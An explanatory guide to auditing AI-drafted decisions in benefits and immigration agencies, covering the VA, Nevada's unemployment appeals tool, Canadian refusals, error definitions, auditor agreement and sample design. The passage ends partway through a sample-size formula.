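# Auditing AI-drafted decisions in benefits and immigration agencies

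## How agencies decide claims in bulk and where AI drafts enter

Benefits and immigration agencies decide who gets a disability payment, unemployment insurance, a veteran's pension or asylum. The US Social Security Administration receives roughly two million disability applications a year. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 600,000 benefit claims pending in mid-2026, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. For each claim, an official has to read a file that is sometimes thousands of pages long, apply the rules and write a decision. Some agencies now use an AI system for part of the reading or writing. An official then checks its output and signs the decision.

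An AI draft is the system's output, which can be a summary of the evidence, a recommended outcome or the full text of a decision. The reviewer is the official who checks the draft and signs the decision. An auditor examines a sample of decisions that other people signed, to measure or improve their quality. Agencies have audited decisions written by people for decades, and most of what is known about auditing comes from that work. There are few studies of AI drafts in working agencies.

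### A disability claim and an asylum claim

Suppose a warehouse worker injures her back and can no longer work. She applies to Social Security, which passes the medical question to a state agency working under federal rules. An examiner there collects her records, consults a staff doctor or psychologist, and makes the first decision. If the examiner denies the claim, she can ask for a reconsideration, and a different examiner at the state agency reviews the file. After a second denial, she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Social Security employee whose independence the law protects. The judge questions her, often hears from a vocational expert as well, and decides the claim afresh. If the judge also denies it, she can ask for review by the Appeals Council, which is still part of the agency. She can sue in federal district court only after going through all of these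 steps.

The court checks whether the judge applied the law properly and whether reasonable evidence supports the findings, rather than deciding the claim afresh. If it finds a fault, it usually orders a remand, which sends the case back for a new decision without settling who was right. A reversal, where an appeal body replaces the decision with the opposite one, is rarer in the courts.

Veterans have a separate system. Raters at the Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the VA that processes claims, decide whether a condition stems from military service and rate its severity as a percentage, which sets the monthly payment. A veteran who disagrees can send in new evidence, ask a more senior employee to review the same file, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges work for the VA but outside the benefits administration. Board decisions can be appealed to the Court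 of Appeals for Veterans Claims, a specialised federal court. In spring 2026, The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, reported on a claim that John Cordle, a retired Navy officer, filed in 2022 for sleep apnoea and restless legs. The VA denied it three times before the Board approved it. The approval raised his rating from 40 to 80 percent and his payment by $1,400 a month.

An asylum claim relies on different evidence, mostly the applicant's own account and reports on conditions in the home country, but it goes through similar levels of review. In the United States, an applicant who is not already facing deportation applies to US Citizenship and Immigration Services, where an asylum officer interviews him. If the officer does not grant asylum and the applicant has no other legal status, the officer refers him to an immigration court, which is part of the Department of Justice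 and not the independent judiciary. An immigration judge hears the claim anew, with a government lawyer on the other side. Either side can appeal a loss to the Board of Immigration Appeals, also in the Department of Justice. The applicant can then take the case to a federal court of appeals.

In the United Kingdom, the Home Office, the interior ministry, makes the first decision. A caseworker interviews the applicant, assesses their account and writes a letter granting or refusing protection. A refused applicant can usually appeal to an independent tribunal. Any further appeal is limited to points of law.

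In all of these appeal systems, a refusal goes no further unless somebody appeals. Many people don't, so the first official's decision is final for them, even if it contains errors.

### Signing someone else's draft

Long before AI, officials signed decisions that their staff had drafted. After a Social Security hearing, the judge decides the claim and sends instructions to a decision writer, usually a lawyer or paralegal on the agency's staff. The writer drafts a long, reasoned decision from those instructions, and the judge edits and signs it. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a staff attorney starts work before the judge has decided. The attorney reads the file, works out a proposed outcome and drafts the decision for a judge to sign.

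Some of this experience applies directly to AI drafts. A judge who relies on a draft also relies on the drafter's reading of the file, and may well miss any page the drafter missed. Kate Kovarovic, a lawyer who left the Board in January 2026, told The War Horse that a single file can hold thousands of pieces of evidence and take days or weeks to review properly. She expected exhausted attorneys to miss things under a higher production quota (the number of decisions the agency expects of them). A signature on a draft does not prove that the signer has read the evidence, whether an attorney or an AI wrote the draft.

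A Social Security judge has seen the witness and reached a conclusion before the draft arrives, so he can check the draft against his own view, whereas a Board judge receives the proposed outcome and the draft together. An AI system that recommends an outcome puts the reviewer in roughly the Board judge's position. Findings about Social Security judges and their writers may therefore make review of AI drafts look safer than it is.

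AI programs also draft faster than people. A staff attorney produces a few decisions a week, but a program that writes one in minutes can produce more than a judge has time to read. The reviewer's reading time then limits output, which gives managers a reason to shorten it. A judge can also ask a human drafter why she left out a doctor's report, and over the years learns which drafters need watching. If the judge asks an AI system for an explanation, that explanation may also need checking.

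A program can make the same mistake in every file that has the same feature, whereas fifty attorneys would make a variety of mistakes. In April 2026, the VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found a problem of this kind in 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters, which omitted findings in the claimant's favour and had incomplete evidence summaries, FedScoop reported. A repeated error does more harm, but auditors can find it more easily once they know what to look for, and the agency can correct it in one place.

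### Summary, recommendation, decision

What the reviewer has to check depends on what the AI system produced.

An evidence summary is the most modest and most common of the three uses. The VA's main tool of this kind is Automated Decision Support, part of a $485 million contract with IBM. It searches the veteran's file and federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the rater. The VA began with conditions that the law presumes to come from military service, such as certain cancers after toxic exposure. Paul Shute, the VA's former director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that by spring 2026 the tool covered more than 170 of the diagnostic codes the VA uses to classify disabilities. The tool is attractive because it helps with a slow part of the process. By Shute's figures, gathering and digesting evidence, and then giving the veteran a decision, took up about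 86 percent of the time a claim was pending, while making the decision was among the quickest parts.

A summary leaves the outcome to the rater, which is why the VA can tell Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. But a rater who works from the summary will not weigh a report that it omits. In 2023 the inspector general found that the tool failed to recognise duplicates, identified false evidence and missed relevant information, and that this led to inaccurate decisions. The VA made changes, which the inspector general accepted in December 2025. Jason Anderson, a rater who left in May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". He got through more claims with it, but he often had to find what it had missed. His is one person's account from before the inspector general accepted the changes, but anyone reviewing a summary has the same job of looking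 for what it left out.

The VA has also been trying AI earlier in the claims process. At a hearing in April 2026, a congressman said the department had been piloting a program since August 2025 that uses medical records to fill in the questionnaires doctors normally complete after examining a veteran. The department's website still listed a similar program as not yet deployed.

Social Security's nearest equivalent to the VA's summary tool is IMAGEN, which the agency introduced in the early 2020s. It searches medical records for passages relevant to the disability rules and shows them to the examiner. An older program, Quick Disability Determinations, uses a statistical model to pick out applications that are very likely to succeed and moves them to the front of the queue. An examiner still decides each one, but can infer the model's prediction from the application's place in the fast queue.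 Social Security also has software called Insight that checks the text of human-drafted hearing decisions for likely errors. In Britain, the Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers.

With a recommended outcome, the system also proposes an answer. The VA planned a tool of this kind, Smart Ratings Recommendation, and listed it in its December 2025 inventory of AI programs. Along with the evidence, the tool would have given raters a proposed disability rating to review and approve. When The War Horse asked about it in spring 2026, the department replied that it had paused the project indefinitely and had no release date. No later announcement appears to have revived it, so as of late 2026 the largest American example of a recommended outcome in disability benefits remains an unreleased plan.

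Besides a recommendation, a full written decision contains the findings of fact, the law and the reasoning that connects them. The reviewer has more to check than with a recommendation alone, and more material that looks finished. The clearest example is a system for unemployment appeals in Nevada.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When Nevada refuses someone unemployment benefits, or an employer objects to a payment, the losing side can appeal to a referee at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation. The referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and issues a written decision. During the pandemic the backlog of appeals passed 40,000. The department began talking to Google in 2023 about using AI to write the decisions, and state officials approved a contract in August 2024.

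A referee still conducts the hearing, by video. Software transcribes it, and the transcript and documents go to the AI system. Gizmodo reported in September 2024 that the state used retrieval-augmented generation rather than training its own model. In this method, a program finds relevant passages in a database, here Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and supplies them to a general-purpose language model, which drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. The referee signs the draft if they agree with it. Otherwise, they revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

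That last rule would give an auditor a useful record of disagreements, but it triggers an inquiry only when someone changes a draft, not when someone signs a wrong one.

The project took much longer than its sponsors expected. By March 2026 the tool had still not gone live, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million total price, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department had been testing the tool on old appeals to see whether it reached the right result. In some tests the tool cited the wrong Nevada law, and in others it failed to take in all the documents from the appeal. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said his staff had fixed both faults.

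The contract required 90 percent of the AI's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and Sewell's department wanted the true figure to be a bit higher. An auditor would want to know whether the workers decided each old case themselves before seeing the AI's ruling, or read the ruling and asked whether it seemed right. An auditor would also ask whether a correct outcome based on the wrong statute counted as a success, and whether the test cases were typical or mostly simple. The department does not appear to have published the answers. There is also no public figure for how often the referees' own decisions were wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether 90 percent would be better or worse than the referees' accuracy.

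The time savings are just as hard to establish. In mid-2024, the department's IT administrator, Carl Stanfield, said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that the old process took three hours on average. He later gave another set of figures in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. By March 2026, the department was describing a range that started at ten minutes.

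| Account | Decision without AI | AI draft | Referee's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nevada Independent, mid-2024 | 3 hours on average | within 5 minutes | no figure |
| Route Fifty, May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| The Nevada Independent, March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

These figures are all officials' estimates. By the 2026 figures, an AI draft and its review take 15 to 35 minutes in total, which saves a lot of time on a three-hour case but loses time on a simple one that a referee could write up in ten minutes. Before the later figures came out, Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would see the savings it hoped for only if the review was "very cursory".

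Stanfield's defence of a short check has some merit. He told Route Fifty that referees know what they are looking for because they took part in the hearing. That gives them an advantage over a VA rater who has only the file, and it should help them notice when a draft misstates the testimony. It helps less with legal errors. Stanfield also said that referees would no longer have to research the law as intensively, because the tool would find the right provision and they would verify it. But citing the wrong law was one of the two faults found in testing, and referees who do less research will find it harder to notice.

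An error that the referee misses may be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out to Gizmodo that a Nevada court hearing a further appeal cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. An invented fact in an AI draft could therefore bind the court if the referee signed the decision. Matthew Dahl, a legal-AI researcher, said in the same report that once a human has edited an AI draft, it may be difficult to tell whether the human or the AI introduced a mistake. Agencies could largely solve this problem by keeping the unedited draft with the signed decision.

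It is unclear whether any of this is now happening to real claimants. In May 2025, ten months before the launch was due, Stanfield was already describing the tool in the present tense and saying it made the process four times faster. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a government technology award, listed a cut in turnaround of up to 75 percent among its results. It also cited timeliness benchmarks from the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor sets such standards for unemployment appeals. The claims of faster processing are hard to reconcile with the March 2026 account, in which the department was still preparing to put the tool into use "in the coming weeks". The earlier figures most likely came from trials or were projections.

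Little has been published about the tool since March. *Wrong answers, faster*, a spring 2026 opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, treats the tool as already in service but gives no launch date or results. Nothing published since then appears to confirm the launch, or to report how many decisions the tool has drafted, how many drafts the referees changed or how many rulings were overturned on appeal. There seems to be little basis yet for calling Nevada a success or a disaster.

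Even if the launch were confirmed, the 90 percent threshold would not determine how many final decisions are wrong. In 1,000 appeals, a tool that just met its contract would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees corrected 80 of those before signing (a catch rate of 80 percent), 20 wrong decisions would go out, but if they corrected only 20, 80 would. Referees can also change a correct draft into a wrong decision. If they did that to 2 percent of the 900 correct drafts, they would add 18 errors. The same tool could therefore leave 38 or 98 people in 1,000 with a wrong decision, depending on the referees' catch rate, even though it met its contract and a referee signed every decision.

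Sewell has said that his department must have a human review everything it does with AI, and VA officials have told Congress much the same about disability claims. Neither agency has shown publicly whether these reviews find the errors, which people who rely on those assurances need to know.

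## Deciding what counts as an error

An agency cannot calculate an error rate or a catch rate until it decides what counts as an error. A decision can be wrong in four ways. The outcome may be wrong because the agency refuses someone who qualifies or pays someone who doesn't. The official may get facts wrong or leave them out. The written reasons may fail to explain the outcome. Or the agency may not follow the required procedure, for example by sending a refusal without appeal instructions.

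Suppose Social Security denies the claim of the warehouse worker with the injured back. To qualify, she needs a condition that has lasted, or will probably last, at least twelve months. Her records show that she was fit for work again after nine, so the outcome is right. But the examiner wrote that she had never had surgery, although the surgeon's report is in the file. His stated reason for the denial was that she could have kept lifting boxes throughout, and he did not mention the twelve-month rule. He did send her correct instructions for requesting a reconsideration. An auditor would pass this denial on outcome and procedure and fail it on facts and reasons.

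If she had still been unable to work after a year, the same denial would also have been wrong in its outcome. Another examiner might summarise her records accurately, explain his decision well and follow every step, yet still deny a valid claim because he overestimated how long she could stand.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, argues against counting only wrong outcomes as errors. Agencies may be tempted to do so because the money depends on the outcome. But an official who reaches the right result for the wrong reasons may repeat the mistake in a case where it changes the result. The argument is stronger for an AI system, since its mistakes tend to repeat.

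The 8,000 faulty VA decisions that the inspector general reported in April 2026 show how much the definition of an error matters. The VA had granted monthly payments to the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from military service. A program applying fixed rules made these decisions with no reviewer, so they were not AI drafts. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined two samples of 80 and estimated how many of about 8,100 grants had each fault.

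| Fault | Estimated number of grants |
|---|---|
| Wrong payment | at least 190 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | about 6,500 |
| Notice without the findings in the claimant's favour | at least 7,000 |
| Evidence not properly listed | at least 8,000 |

The error rate is about 2 percent if only wrong payments count and about 99 percent if incomplete evidence lists count as well. Failing to tell a survivor about a finding in her favour matters much more to her than putting an internal sheet in the wrong order, because the finding generally binds the officials who handle her case later, and she could lose out in a future dispute if she never hears of it.

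The VA's own auditors had a separate checklist for automated decisions that focused on whether the program had reached the right outcome, so they passed many decisions with the other faults. An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, and the agency closed the report that month without fixing them. In March 2025, after the inspector general's team shared its findings, the VA dropped a rule requiring a long explanation in each decision. About 7,900 of the grants did not meet that requirement. The inspector general's team agreed that a short explanation is often enough. However, dropping the rule would lower a future error count without improving any decision. The VA later revised the checklist, and the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on that point in July 2026.

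### How strictly to judge

An auditor also needs a standard of review, a rule for how far to defer to the official who signed the decision. Under the most deferential standard, the auditor flags only errors that no competent person could dispute. Under the least deferential, the auditor decides the case afresh, ideally without seeing the draft or the first result (a blind re-decision).

The main argument for deference is that many of these decisions depend on judgement. *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, includes a hypothetical case from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A veteran says in one statement that he hurt his back in 1951 and in another that it was 1953. One official may think the discrepancy damages his credibility, while an auditor may think it trivial. The VA told its auditors not to record an error in such cases.

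Deference also protects adjudicators' independence. An auditor who marks down every decision she would have made differently is in effect deciding the cases herself, and an agency could use such audits to push judges towards denials. In the early 1980s, Social Security's Bellmon Review singled out judges who were especially inclined to grant benefits. Ho and colleagues report that the program led to litigation and a political backlash that ended it. Deference also lets an agency audit far more cases on the same budget, because an auditor who decides a case afresh has to read the whole file, which may take as long as the original decision did.

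But a deferential auditor can pass very different decisions on similar cases. Ho and colleagues cite two judges in the same Social Security hearing office who had similar claimants but granted 89 percent and 19 percent of claims. It is hard to believe that both were right about nearly everyone, yet an auditor looking for indisputable errors might find few in either judge's work. In 1997, VA staff looked at about 50 cases in which the Board had granted benefits that a regional office had denied. GAO reports that in most of them the Board weighed the same evidence differently. A deferential auditor might have found no error in many of the original denials.

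Some agencies use an intermediate test: whether an appeal body would overturn the decision. Adjudicators are likely to respect it because it comes from outside the audit team, and it extends some of the protection of an appeal to people who never file one. Its weakness is that courts usually defer on the facts. The veterans' court, for instance, cannot overturn a finding that has a plausible basis in the record, so an auditor using this test will pass some findings she thinks are wrong. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may justify a stricter check inside the agency.

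It seems best to judge an AI draft and the signed decision by different standards. A judge's independence gives an auditor a reason to defer to the judge's view of a witness, but an AI system has no such independence. The auditor can examine the draft strictly and the reviewer's decision with more deference, and keep both results. She can also record differences of judgement separately from errors. By 2002, the Veterans Benefits Administration was entering such differences in its database because it thought they would show where officials needed training.

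### The definitions agencies use

At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, attorneys in a quality office check a random sample of human-drafted decisions each month before the Board issues them. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, explained that they look only for errors the Board describes as "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. A majority of the attorneys and their chief must agree before the office reports an error to the judge. The Board has three categories:

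- A customer service error could significantly affect the veteran's experience of dealing with the Board.
- A procedural error is a failure to follow the proper process.
- A clear and unmistakable error is a mistake of fact or law without which the outcome would have been manifestly different.

Errors in the first two categories count whether or not they affect the outcome. None of the three categories specifically covers inadequate reasons, although the veterans' court sends cases back on that ground more often than on any other. The attorneys also correct small slips, such as wrong dates, without counting them as errors. They should probably count these slips in AI drafts, because a wrong date may mean the system took a passage from the wrong document.

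In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked under the current appeals system, which gave the Board an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. Between 2020 and 2022, the most common error was sending a case back to the benefits administration unnecessarily, which accounted for 31 percent of errors. Failing to address an issue accounted for 14 percent, and failing to address one of the veteran's arguments accounted for 12 percent.

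The Board used to calculate its accuracy rate differently. Around 2001, its auditors checked six areas, including reasons and format, and a decision failed if it had a single fault in any of them. The Board reported 87 percent accuracy that year. When it left out format errors such as spelling and layout at GAO's request, the figure rose to 92 percent. Readers therefore can't tell from the published rates of 87 percent in 2001 and 91.9 percent in 2022 whether the decisions improved.

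Social Security's definition is broader. According to Ho and colleagues, the agency considers a decision high quality if it is "factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record, and policy compliant". That covers most of what an auditor would want to check, but an agency still has to turn it into specific questions before auditors will apply it consistently.

The Veterans Benefits Administration and the inspector general's auditors disagree about what counts as an error. According to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, the agency classed about 83 percent of claims as error-free in its public data for 2026, up from around 79 percent in 2024. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits for the inspector general, told NOTUS that the agency uses a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any departure from department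 policy or federal law and find a higher error rate.

She gave no figure for all claims, and the inspector general's published estimates measure other things. GovForum (2025) summarised an earlier review in which the inspector general's team sampled 100 claims and estimated that about 55 percent had deficiencies. These ranged from errors that could change a payment to unnecessary medical examinations. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) covered only cuts to existing benefits. According to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*, the team estimated that staff had mishandled 9,300 of 27,100 such cases, or about 34 percent.

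Neither estimate proves the 83 percent false, because the first is older and the second covers one kind of case that may be unusually prone to error. The two offices could settle much of the argument by each applying its own test to the same random sample and publishing both results. Until then, the agency's figure is best read as the share of claims that passed its checklist.

### Errors to name on the form for AI drafts

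An agency that records only "wrong facts" will not learn what to fix in its AI system. The audit form should list the faults that such systems are prone to, with instructions for finding each one.

| Error | What the auditor should compare |
|---|---|
| Omitted evidence | The documents in the file with those the draft discusses |
| Invented or misattributed evidence | Each factual statement with its source page |
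| Wrong or repealed law | Each citation and quotation with the law that applied to the claim |
| Text from another person's case | Names, dates, jobs and diagnoses with the claimant's own records |
| Fluent reasons that do not support the outcome | The outcome with what the reasons alone would justify |

Nevada's unemployment tool cited the wrong law in testing. The clearest recent example of an error elsewhere comes from Canada, where the immigration department refused permanent residence in February 2026 to Kémy Adé, a health researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The department said her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed, but its refusal letter listed duties she had never performed or claimed to perform, such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. According to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a Canadian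 lawyer's account that draws on the Toronto Star's reporting, the department included a notice with the letter stating that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified the output. The department reopened the file after her lawyer asked for reconsideration.

The AI system may not have invented the duties. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, reported that the department had used a different occupation code from the one Adé submitted. Somebody may have entered the wrong code, and the system may then have accurately described the occupation that code refers to. Either way, an auditor can record that the duties appear nowhere in her application. To find the cause, the auditor would need the unedited draft and a log of what the officer entered.

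The department's position on AI is also unclear. It told New Canadian Media that officers are not allowed to use generative AI when deciding an application (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*). That is hard to reconcile with the notice, unless the department regards summarising a file as separate from deciding the case.

A second Canadian case shows why an auditor should not guess at causes. In November 2026, Federal Court judge Angus Grant ruled on a refugee tribunal's decision to strip a man of his refugee status. The tribunal had quoted a Federal Court ruling that did not exist. Language models are known to invent case law, but Mach (2026) reported in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* that the man's own lawyer blamed carelessness. The tribunal tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. The auditor should write "quotation not found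 in any ruling" on the form and leave the cause open.

Grant's reasoning also offers a way to grade such errors. He would not have minded much if the tribunal had forgotten the citation for a real ruling, or had paraphrased the law accurately without a citation. But the tribunal had used the false quotation to answer the central question in the case, whether harassment was a serious enough crime to rule out refugee status. Reviewers could likewise record on an audit form whether the outcome depends on each error.

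In 2026, the VA sent Paul Rushing, an Army veteran, a denial letter that discussed medical problems unrelated to his and attributed to his doctor an opinion on a question the doctor had never evaluated. Rushing concluded that staff had pasted in parts of another veteran's letter. In July he sent a VA physician's note supporting his claim, and the VA denied the claim again within days without assessing the note, according to documents that NOTUS reviewed. There is no sign that AI wrote either denial. Officials make these errors too, so an agency needs to know how often such errors occur in human-drafted decisions before it can say that AI has made them more common.

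Omissions are hardest to see when the auditor reads the same summary as the official. Since 2018, Canadian immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook, which condenses pages of an application into a few lines. According to Mach (2026), in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, officers who used it did not base their decisions on a complete review of the application.

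Canadian lawyers also describe refusals with reasons that could apply to almost anyone. Cassandra Fultz told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees letters stating only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay", with no discussion of the applicant's evidence. These are lawyers' accounts of their own cases and do not establish that AI wrote the letters. A language model could produce a longer, more polished version of the same empty reasoning, and a hurried reviewer would accept it more easily.

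### Counting wrongful grants and wrongful denials separately

A wrongful denial can leave a disabled person without an income or send a refugee back to danger. A wrongful grant costs public money and can weaken confidence in the program. Auditors can't tell from a single error rate which kind of error an agency is making.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claimants, of whom 500 qualify. Before it introduces an AI system, its officials wrongly deny 50 claims and wrongly grant 50. Afterwards, they wrongly deny 90 and wrongly grant 10. The error rate is 10 percent both before and after, but the share of qualified people wrongly denied rises from 10 percent to 18 percent.

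This could easily happen unnoticed. Internal figures that NOTUS obtained show that the VA denied 35 percent of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39 percent in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The published accuracy rate doesn't show whether the additional denials were correct. Wrongful grants are also easy to miss, because a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal and in many systems nobody else can. An audit may be the only check on them.

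Auditors should record errors in payment amounts in the same way. The VA's automated processing of death claims paid some people who did not qualify, and it also failed to pay some surviving spouses an extra allowance for a caregiver. Adding the two together measures financial inaccuracy but does not show who lost money.

### Checking that auditors agree

If two auditors would mark the same decision differently, the error rate depends partly on who did the audit. An agency can measure how often auditors disagree by having two of them mark the same decisions independently.

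| | Auditor B: error | Auditor B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A: error** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Auditor A: no error** | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 decisions, which sounds good. But most decisions have no error, so two auditors who marked files at random would also agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

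kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Auditor A finds errors in 20 percent of files and Auditor B in 15 percent. By chance, both would mark an error in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percent of files, and both would mark no error in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 percent. Chance agreement is 71 percent, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often describe 0.48 as moderate, but it is poor for an audit because the auditors agree on only 10 of the 25 decisions in which at least one of them finds an error.

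Kappa can be misleading when errors are rare. If each auditor flagged only 5 of the 100 decisions, and both flagged only one of the same decisions, they would agree on 92 decisions, but kappa would fall to about 0.16. An agency should therefore publish the full table along with kappa. It should also calculate kappa separately for each type of error, since auditors may agree about missing documents but often disagree about weak reasons.

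Auditors can agree and still be wrong, because two people who use the same narrow checklist will miss the same faults. The Board's group discussions of possible errors have a related weakness, because they cover only what the first attorney noticed. According to GovForum, the inspector general recommended that the benefits administration add a formal second review of claims in which its auditors had found nothing wrong. The second auditor should mark the file before seeing the first one's result, and the agency should keep both original marks even after the auditors settle their differences.

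## Drawing and sizing the sample

An agency that issues thousands of decisions a month can't have auditors reread them all, so it estimates the error rate from a sample. The published examples come from audits of human-drafted decisions and of software that applies fixed rules, but the same arithmetic works for AI drafts.

An auditor first needs a list of every decision the audit is meant to cover. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023), written for audits of predictive models, advises settling this before calculating a sample size. If the auditor can't draw from the full list, she should state her results only for the decisions she could draw from.

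In fiscal year 2013, the Veterans Benefits Administration audited a random sample of completed claims from each of 57 regional offices. According to GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014), the agency's database did not always show which office had made the final decision on a claim that had moved between offices. Staff therefore replaced about 10 percent of the 14,286 claims they first drew. Claims that the agency moved to even out workloads had been less accurate the year before (82.6 percent, against 86.5 percent for the rest), so the replacements probably made the published accuracy rate a little too high.

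A list of AI drafts will also be incomplete if the case system records the use of AI only when a reviewer accepts the draft. The drafts that reviewers rejected will be missing, and the AI system will look better than it is. The case system should record each draft when the AI produces it.

A sample can also miss part of the year. In 2002, GAO found that the Board of Veterans' Appeals was not ensuring that its sample included decisions from the end of the fiscal year, though this made no material difference to its accuracy rate for 2001. A gap of a few weeks could matter much more for AI drafts if the agency installed a new model version in that time.

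### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every decision on the list has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each, often taking a larger share of the small groups. In a targeted sample, the auditor picks cases where she expects errors, such as those that software has flagged.

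| Sample | What it can estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | The overall error rate | Failures in small groups |
| Stratified | The rate in each stratum, and the overall rate after weighting | Failures in groups that nobody thought to separate |
| Targeted | The rate among the kind of case chosen | Errors in every other kind of case |

A simple random sample of 164 files will include only about three from a group that makes up 2 percent of decisions. Ho and colleagues add that auditors may spend much of their time on kinds of cases they already know have few errors. Targeted samples find more errors for the same effort, but they can't show how common errors are overall. The US tax agency therefore runs both kinds of audit, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes. Its research audits use a representative sample of all taxpayers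 to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, while its operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax due.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) shows how an unweighted rate can mislead. The VA's rating software uses fixed rules to warn staff of likely mistakes and to calculate ratings and start dates. Staff can override its results. The inspector general's team sampled 244 of these overrides from April to September 2024 and counted an override as faulty if it was unwarranted or had no valid justification on file.

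| What staff overruled | Estimated overrides | Sampled | Faulty in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against an unnecessary re-examination | 664 | 137 | 94 |
| Warning against rating the same symptoms twice | 25,949 | 61 | 22 |
| Prompt to consider an allowance for housebound veterans | 11,371 | 10 | 0 |
| Rating calculator | 12,608 | 24 | 0 |
| Start-date calculator | 162 | 12 | 0 |

In the sample, 116 of 244 overrides (48 percent) were faulty, but the team estimated that only 19 percent of all 50,800 overrides were. Re-examination overrides, most of which were faulty, made up about 1 percent of the total but 56 percent of the sample. Each one in the sample stood for about five overrides, while each housebound override stood for more than 1,100. To weight the results, an auditor multiplies each stratum's error rate by its number of decisions, adds the products and divides by the total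 number of decisions.

Weighting works only if every decision on the list had a known chance of selection above zero. If auditors read only flagged files, weighting can't be used to estimate the error rate among unflagged ones. The agency would also have to draw a random sample of unflagged files. Reusing old audits causes a similar problem. Financial auditors, for example, often check the largest companies by default, and simulations in *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) showed that this can bias estimates if nobody corrects for it.

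A sample that takes the same number of cases from each office every month may need to be weighted by workload. The Veterans Benefits Administration drew about 21 claims a month from each regional office, regardless of how many the office had completed. Boston completed 453 claims in November 2012, with 94 percent accuracy, and 2,023 in August 2013, with 82 percent. Each sampled claim represented about 22 claims in November and 96 in August, but the agency counted them equally. Weighting the months by workload lowers Boston's accuracy for the year from 89.9 percent to about 88.4 percent. GAO found that weighting lowered the national accuracy rate only slightly, from 89.5 percent to 89.1 percent, but changed the ranking of offices. Reno rose from 34th to 22nd, and Los Angeles fell from 46th to 56th.

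### Sampling before or after issue

If an agency samples decisions before it issues them, the official can correct an error before it harms anyone. He is also more likely to remember the case when the feedback arrives, as Ho and colleagues point out. Social Security's regional staff check random files at several stages before a decision is final. The disadvantages are delay and the risk that auditors will influence outcomes that the law leaves to someone else.

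An error rate from this kind of sample describes the decisions that officials signed, which may differ from the ones that claimants received. The Board samples at this point, and Curda found in 2023 that it did not track whether judges corrected the errors its attorneys reported. Under a procedure the Board adopted in December 2024, judges have ten days to say whether they will make a correction, according to a later update on Curda's recommendations. The Board reports that most judges agree. An auditor could read the issued decisions to check that the corrections were made.

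Sampling decisions after they are issued measures what claimants received, including any errors introduced after signature, such as a letter that omits a finding. But the agency then has to reopen a wrong decision to fix it, and feedback may come months late. Social Security takes an intermediate approach to hearing decisions. It selects cases for possible review before carrying out the judge's decision, and its Appeals Council can take up a case on its own initiative within 60 days of that decision.

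For AI-drafted decisions, an agency can get most of the benefit of both methods by having auditors mark the unedited draft, the signed decision and the letter for each sampled case. The agency should choose the files only after the reviewer has signed, because a reviewer who knows an auditor will read a file may check it more carefully than the others.

### How many files to read

The usual formula for the size of a simple random sample is:

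n₀ = z²p(1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the accuracy rate the agency expects, and E is the margin of error it will accept. The value of z depends on how confident the agency wants to be. For 95 percent confidence z is 1.96, which means that if the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the ranges it calculated would contain the true rate. When the list is short, the agency can read slightly fewer files. The finite-population correction adjusts for this, with N as the number of decisions on the list:

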